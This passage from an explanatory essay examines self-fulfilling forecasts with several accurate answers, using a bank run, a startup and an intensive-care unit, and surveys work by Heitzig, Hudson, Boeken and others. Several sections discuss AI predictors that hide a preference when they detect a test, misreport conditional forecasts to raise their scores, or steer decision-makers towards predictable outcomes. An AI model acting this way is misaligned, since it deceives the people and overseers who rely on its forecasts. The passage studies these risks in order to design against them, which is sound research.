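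The tester gives the predictor many invented publics with known response functions and varies the wording of the question. Asking for the probability that there will be no run turns the fixed points 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 into 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The tester also varies the first forecast that the predictor considers. Different explanations for its choices then lead to different patterns, shown here as the announced chance of a run:

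| What drives the choice | Asked about a run | Asked about no run | Start moved from 0.5 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of choosing the lowest number | 0.1 | 0.9 | no change |
| Starting point | depends on start | depends on start | moves from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Preference for the bank's survival | 0.1 | 0.1 | no change |

If the predictor chooses the bank's survival under every wording and from every starting point, that is evidence of something beyond a habit of favouring certain numbers or a basin of attraction. If wording and starting points varied at random and the predictor had no tendency towards either outcome, the chance of it choosing survival in all of twenty cases would be about one in a million.

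The pattern could still come from a belief rather than a preference. Having learned that most banks survive most weeks, a predictor might start its search at low probabilities of failure regardless of the question or the suggested starting point. The tester would need cases where the harmful outcome is the usual one, such as a restaurant that will probably close within a few years. A predictor that follows base rates would choose the forecast of closure, unlike one that prefers survival. Replacing the bank with something unimportant, such as the colour of a light, would show whether the choice depends on the stakes.

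Whether the predictor recognises the test also matters. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which language models detected that they were being evaluated and behaved differently. A model could hide its preference during the test and act on it elsewhere without losing accuracy, because the forecasts it chooses among are equally accurate.

To measure how strong a preference is, the tester could move the fixed points so that the preferred outcome scores less. If the accurate forecasts were 0.2 and 0.9, the forecast that favors the bank's survival would score 0.14 less than the other under the quadratic rule. A predictor that still chose it would value survival at at least 0.2 points, because the choice lowers the chance of a run by 70 percentage points. A predictor that switched to 0.9 might have no preference or only a weak one, and a weak preference would still be enough to decide between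 0.1 and 0.9.

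## Rules that leave the predictor nothing to choose

When several forecasts would be accurate, a predictor's learning dynamics, priors or preferences can each determine which one it gives. A designer can prevent this by writing down a selection rule in advance, as Bengio and colleagues propose for the program that picks among fixed points, or by asking a question that has only one correct answer.

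Even when a written rule leaves the predictor no choice, the forecast can depend on something arbitrary, such as how an editor words the question. Suppose the newspaper's AI always announces the lowest fixed point. If the editor asks for the chance of a run, it announces 0.1. If the editor asks for the chance of no run, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and the AI again announces 0.1, which now implies a 90% chance of a run.

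Heitzig proposes a rule to remove the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and the rule treats an event and its opposite alike. He does not try to stop forecasts from influencing people, since people consult an oracle so they can act on its answer.

### What makes a set self-consistent

In Heitzig's startup example, if the oracle announces a 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 chance of success, that becomes the actual chance. The founder and her investors would also react if the oracle reported a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle reports the set C. If C has one member, this is the ordinary response function. If C is empty, the oracle has in effect declined to answer, and f(C) is the no-information baseline.

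One might require only that the resulting probability belong to the reported set. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement, and neither can be made smaller, because the empty set contains no probability. So no single smallest set exists, and an oracle that reported one of the two would be choosing again. The full range from 0 to 1 always meets the requirement, but it doesn't help the founder.

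Heitzig also points out that a reader may narrow the answer down, settling on some of the reported values and acting as if the oracle had reported only those. His stronger requirement covers every such reading:

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}

A set of probabilities is strongly self-consistent if, whichever part of it a reader acts on, the resulting probability is in the set, and every probability in the set results from a reader acting on some part of it.

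The set {0.1} fails this test. A strongly self-consistent set must contain the baseline, because the empty set is a subset of every set. If the startup would have a 0.4 chance of success without an answer, the set must include 0.4.

### Why there is a smallest one

Write F(C) for the set of all reactions to parts of C. A larger set has more parts, so enlarging C can only add to F(C). The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that an operation with this property has a smallest set for which F(C) = C. In this case the proof is short:

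1. Call a set sealed if no reading of it leads outside, so that F(C) lies within C. The full range from 0 to 1 is sealed.
2. The overlap of sealed sets is also sealed. Any part of the overlap is a part of each set, so the reaction to it lies in each set.
3. Let L be the overlap of all sealed sets. L is sealed, so F(L) lies within L. Any part of F(L) is then a part of L, and the reaction to it lies in F(L), so F(L) is sealed too.
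4. L lies within every sealed set, including F(L). Therefore L = F(L), and since every strongly self-consistent set is sealed, L is the smallest of them.

The second step is the one that fails under the weaker requirement, where {0.1} and {0.9} both qualify but their overlap does not.

The proof allows f to jump, unlike the existence proofs of 1954. No single forecast is accurate for the earlier example, an event that happens exactly when its forecast is at most 1/2. If the event happens when the oracle declines to answer, the oracle's set must contain 1. Announcing only 1 prevents the event, so the set must also contain 0. If the event either certainly happens or certainly does not after the oracle reports both values, the smallest set is {0, 1}, which is correct but gives the reader no information about whether the event will happen.

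To compute the smallest set, the oracle starts with the empty set and repeatedly applies F. Heitzig works through a version of the startup example in which the founder reacts to the midpoint of the reported range, but a wide range unsettles her and pulls the outcome towards the baseline of 0.4. The first steps are:

1. The only part of the empty set is the empty set itself, which gives {0.40}.
2. Announcing 0.40 makes the chance of success about 0.31, which gives {0.31, 0.40}.
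3. Announcing 0.31 alone leads to about 0.23, and announcing both values leads to about 0.27, which gives {0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40}.

Continuing in this way fills the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and leaves some isolated points between that range and 0.40. The resulting set contains the fixed point at 0.1 but not those at 0.8 and 0.9. No finite number of steps reaches 0.1 exactly, so Heitzig allows only closed sets, which include any value that their members approach. If f is continuous, adding these limits completes the calculation.

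### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A filled range with scattered points above it is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that may report only intervals. He proves that the smallest interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that a person would reach by repeatedly asking for a forecast and announcing it. The result holds when the response to single forecasts is continuous and never decreases as the forecast rises, and the reaction to a range lies between the lowest and highest reactions to the individual values in it. For the founder, the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.4.

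Heitzig offers an alternative that he calls even-handed, which is the smallest strongly self-consistent set containing the baseline and every fixed point. If depositors satisfy his condition on ranges, the two rules give these answers for the bank:

| Chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing | Smallest interval | Smallest interval with every fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
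| 0.55 | 0.10 to 0.55 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.95 |

The interval gives a weaker guarantee than an accurate forecast. If the newspaper prints "10% to 55%" and every depositor settles on 20%, the chance of a run is about 16%. The interval contains 16%, but the depositors' estimate of 20% was wrong. The guarantee also assumes that readers settle on the same part of the interval. With thousands of depositors, some may believe the lower end and others the upper end, and the definition doesn't cover this case.

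One could instead extend the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point. Heitzig rejects this rule because its answer may not be self-consistent. With a baseline of 55%, the nearest stable fixed point is 90%, so the newspaper would print "55% to 90%". But if depositors settled on 55%, the chance of a run would be 53.8%, which is outside the interval. Repeated forecasts from there would lead down to 10%.

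### How influence can return

The baseline still decides which basin the smallest interval covers. If the chance of a run without a forecast is 0.59, the newspaper prints "10% to 59%", and if it is 0.61, the newspaper prints "61% to 90%". Heitzig acknowledges that the baseline can determine the answer, but he defends leaving out the other equilibria, arguing that someone who starts at the baseline and keeps asking will not reach them. For anyone who finds this unsatisfactory, he offers the even-handed set, which gives a wider answer. He leaves open which version should be the standard.

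Both versions depend on the oracle's estimates of how people would react, which gives it a new way to influence the outcome. With a baseline of 0.55, an oracle that wanted a higher range could overstate the chance of a run by 1.3 percentage points for every announcement between 0.55 and 0.6. The calculation would then climb past 0.6, and the newspaper would print "55% to 90%" instead of "10% to 55%". A rule that picks the lowest fixed point would require a much larger overstatement, of 5.4 points.

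Heitzig replies by separating estimation from selection, as Bengio and colleagues do. A network, trained only for accuracy, estimates the reactions, and a separate program searches for the smallest set. This removes a reason for the network to acquire a preference, but it would not reveal a preference the network already had.

Honest errors are also harder to find than with single forecasts, because the newspaper leaves many more possible reports unprinted. With endpoints rounded to whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible intervals, and the newspaper prints one a week. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to the unprinted intervals among his open questions.

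Separating the tasks does help with scoring. Heitzig cites earlier work showing that proper scores are hard to extend to sets. In his design, the network gives, for each possible report, a single probability that the event will happen if that report is printed. The developer can therefore score the estimate for the printed report in the ordinary way, without scoring the set.

A wide set may be of little use to readers. Heitzig proves that the smallest set covers the whole range from 0 to 1 only if every strongly self-consistent set does, but even "10% to 90%" is too vague for most depositors, who still have to decide what to do. The chance of a run after that report is 90% if they act on the highest figure they see and 10% if they act on the lowest. The oracle therefore leaves the choice between the two fixed points to readers, who may not realise they are making it.

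### Asking what would happen without the answer

A designer can eliminate multiple equilibria by asking the predictor how likely the event would be if nobody learned its answer. In the bank example, that probability is the baseline. Estimating it raises the same difficulties as it did for a prior, and there can be multiple equilibria again if there is a second predictor.

Heitzig objects that when someone asks what would happen if they never learned the answer, reading the answer makes the premise false, so the answer describes a world they are not in. For the bank, printing the baseline leads to an error of at most 8.1 percentage points because the response curve stays close to the diagonal, but the error can be much larger in other cases.

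*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A counterfactual answer of 90% leads the doctors to give extra care, which makes the answer 70 points too high.

That figure is still useful to the doctors, because it describes what they are trying to prevent. The objection is stronger in the bank example, where depositors would read the printed figure as a forecast of the coming week. The newspaper could label it "the chance of a run if we had printed nothing", but depositors would still need to know the chance of a run now that the newspaper had printed the figure.

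### Forecasts that depend on what people do

No single forecast is accurate for the patients in the intensive-care example. If the forecast is above 70%, the patient gets extra care and has a 20% risk, while any lower figure leads to no extra care and a 90% risk. The hospital can avoid this by asking for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. Forecasts of 20% and 90% are then correct whichever treatment the doctors choose.

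Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that there is exactly one correct conditional forecast when the variable it depends on separates the forecast from the outcome. A variable separates the two if, once its value is known, the forecast has no further effect on the outcome. They also prove that if the designer knows only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the variable separates the two.

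A separating variable is hard to find for the bank. A forecast for each possible decision by the central bank would not be enough, because depositors would still react to the newspaper directly. Conditioning on how much money they withdraw would block that influence, but a run consists of those withdrawals, so the forecast would only state that there will be a run if there is a run. The method works better for a later event, such as the bank closing. The newspaper could print the chance of closure if depositors withdraw 5%, 20% or 40% of their money. These figures have no multiplicity, but they leave out how much depositors will withdraw, and forecasting that amount would bring the multiplicity back.

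A unique correct answer doesn't give the predictor a reason to report it. Suppose the hospital chooses the treatment with the lower predicted risk and uses the quadratic score. If the predictor is honest, the doctors provide extra care and the predictor's expected score is 0.68. If it instead claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the doctors withhold the care. Its forecast of a 90% risk without extra care is then accurate and has an expected score of 0.82. The false figure doesn't lower the predictor's score, because no patient receives the extra care that would disprove it.

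*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which a predictor scores better by misreporting even the forecast for the chosen action. The event has probability 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under the other, and the decision-maker chooses the less predictable action whenever both forecasts are close to the truth. The correct pair of forecasts has an expected squared error of 0.25. Reporting 0.4 for both actions leads the decision-maker to choose the more predictable one and lowers the error to 0.21. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that, for any ordinary scoring rule under which some outcomes are easier to predict than others, misreporting improves the expected score with some decision-makers.

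In the first of their two remedies, the hospital pays the predictor according to how well patients do, plus a small bonus for accuracy. If the bonus is smaller than the difference in value between any two treatments, the predictor does best by leading the doctors to the better treatment and forecasting its result correctly. But someone has to specify what counts as a good result, and the predictor then has a stake in the outcome. Paying the newspaper's AI for weeks without a run would make 0.1 the best of the three fixed points, but only because the designer had already decided that runs were bad.

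The second remedy scores the forecast by its distance from the probability it produces, which is the regret discussed in the section on payoff dominance. The hospital or newspaper doesn't know that probability but can estimate the distance from several similar cases. If n banks receive the same forecast p and a share r of them have runs, an unbiased estimate of the squared error is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

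The subtracted term corrects for sampling error, and the score requires at least two cases. Like the earlier version of regret, it removes the reward for exaggerating but rates 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 equally.

### Predictors that compete

Hudson removes the reward for predictability by having two or more predictors compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. If one of them steers the hospital towards a more predictable outcome, the others' scores rise as much as its own, so the gain cancels out.

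The hospital also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, the hospital considers only the most favourable forecast for each treatment and chooses the treatment for which that forecast is best. If all predictors know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the hospital chooses the best treatment and every predictor forecasts that treatment's result honestly.

Suppose two predictors both claim that extra care would raise the risk of death to 95%. The hospital withholds care, and each predictor's net score is zero. If one of them switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital provides the care. Under the quadratic score, the honest predictor then scores 0.68 and the other −0.445, so the honest one gains 1.125 at its rival's expense. Overstating the benefits of a poor treatment isn't stable either, because if the hospital chooses that treatment, another predictor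 can gain in the same way by forecasting it accurately.

A predictor has no strong reason to be honest about treatments the hospital does not choose, though its rivals can exploit a large error. The hospital can strengthen the incentive to be honest by sometimes choosing at random among treatments it considers acceptable, so it never has to use a dangerous one. Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike and achieves this kind of honesty must have the competitive form, and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

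Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network set the outcome probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose the actions that the models predicted would be best for it, and the training deliberately rewarded the models for influencing this choice.

Models trained without competition became very accurate about the chosen actions, partly by steering the decision-maker towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive training, both kinds of accuracy increased and the decision-maker's results continued to improve. In a second experiment, competition between two slightly different versions of a model removed manipulation the model had already learned, and did so faster than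 removing the reward for it. The predictors in these experiments came from the same model. Hudson proposes studying more realistic environments and predictors with different information next.

The theorem concerns forecasts conditional on each of several actions, so the hospital makes the choice and no fixed point is involved. Competition can also select a fixed point when the forecasts are unconditional, as the following new calculation shows. Suppose two newspapers forecast the run, depositors react to the average of their figures, and each paper is rewarded with its quadratic score minus its rival's. The paper whose figure is closer to the resulting probability then has the higher expected score.

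If both papers announce 0.9, one of them can win by switching to 0.1. The average becomes 0.5, which makes the chance of a run 0.476, slightly closer to 0.1 than to 0.9. If both announce 0.1, neither can gain by switching. A paper that raises its figure moves the average to between 0.1 and 0.55, where the chance of a run is below the average and so closer to the rival's 0.1. A paper that lowers its figure moves the average below 0.1, where the chance of a run is above the average and so again closer to the rival's 0.1. The only equilibrium is for both to announce 0.1, whereas the oracle game had three equilibria.

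The low forecast wins because the midpoint between 0.1 and 0.9 lies in its basin. But this result depends on how depositors combine the two forecasts. If they react only to the higher one, a paper can switch from 0.1 to 0.9, make its own forecast exactly right and win by a wide margin. Designers who wanted to rely on competition would have to know how depositors combine the forecasts.

### Letting the users choose

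A predictor could also list all the fixed points and let someone else choose. In the bank example, it would report that forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true if the newspaper printed them. The editor would then choose one, knowing the effect each would have, and, unlike an AI's training history, could be held accountable for the choice.

This works only if the list stays private until the editor has chosen. If the newspaper prints all three numbers, depositors react to the list, and the resulting chance of a run may not match any of the three. Heitzig's even-handed set comes closest to a list that stays correct after publication, which is why it has to include the values between and around the fixed points.

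The editor's interests may differ from the depositors'. An editor whose paper carries the bank's advertising might choose 0.1, and one who wants a dramatic story might choose 0.9. Readers could not infer the motive from the paper's record, just as they could not infer an AI's preference from its record. The paper could reduce this risk by publishing its reasons afterwards or by giving the decision to a panel that includes depositors.

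The predictor can also still influence the list to some extent. If it leaves out 0.1, the editor will never see what would have followed that forecast. Listing false fixed points is riskier, since the newspaper might print one and find it was wrong.

The list may also be too long to use when it covers many related questions. Twenty unrelated banks need only twenty short lists. But if trouble at one bank slightly affects the others, each entry has to forecast all twenty at once, and there can be 3^20 entries, about 3.5 billion. Someone would have to shorten the list before an editor could use it, and if the predictor did that, it would again be choosing which forecasts the editor could print.
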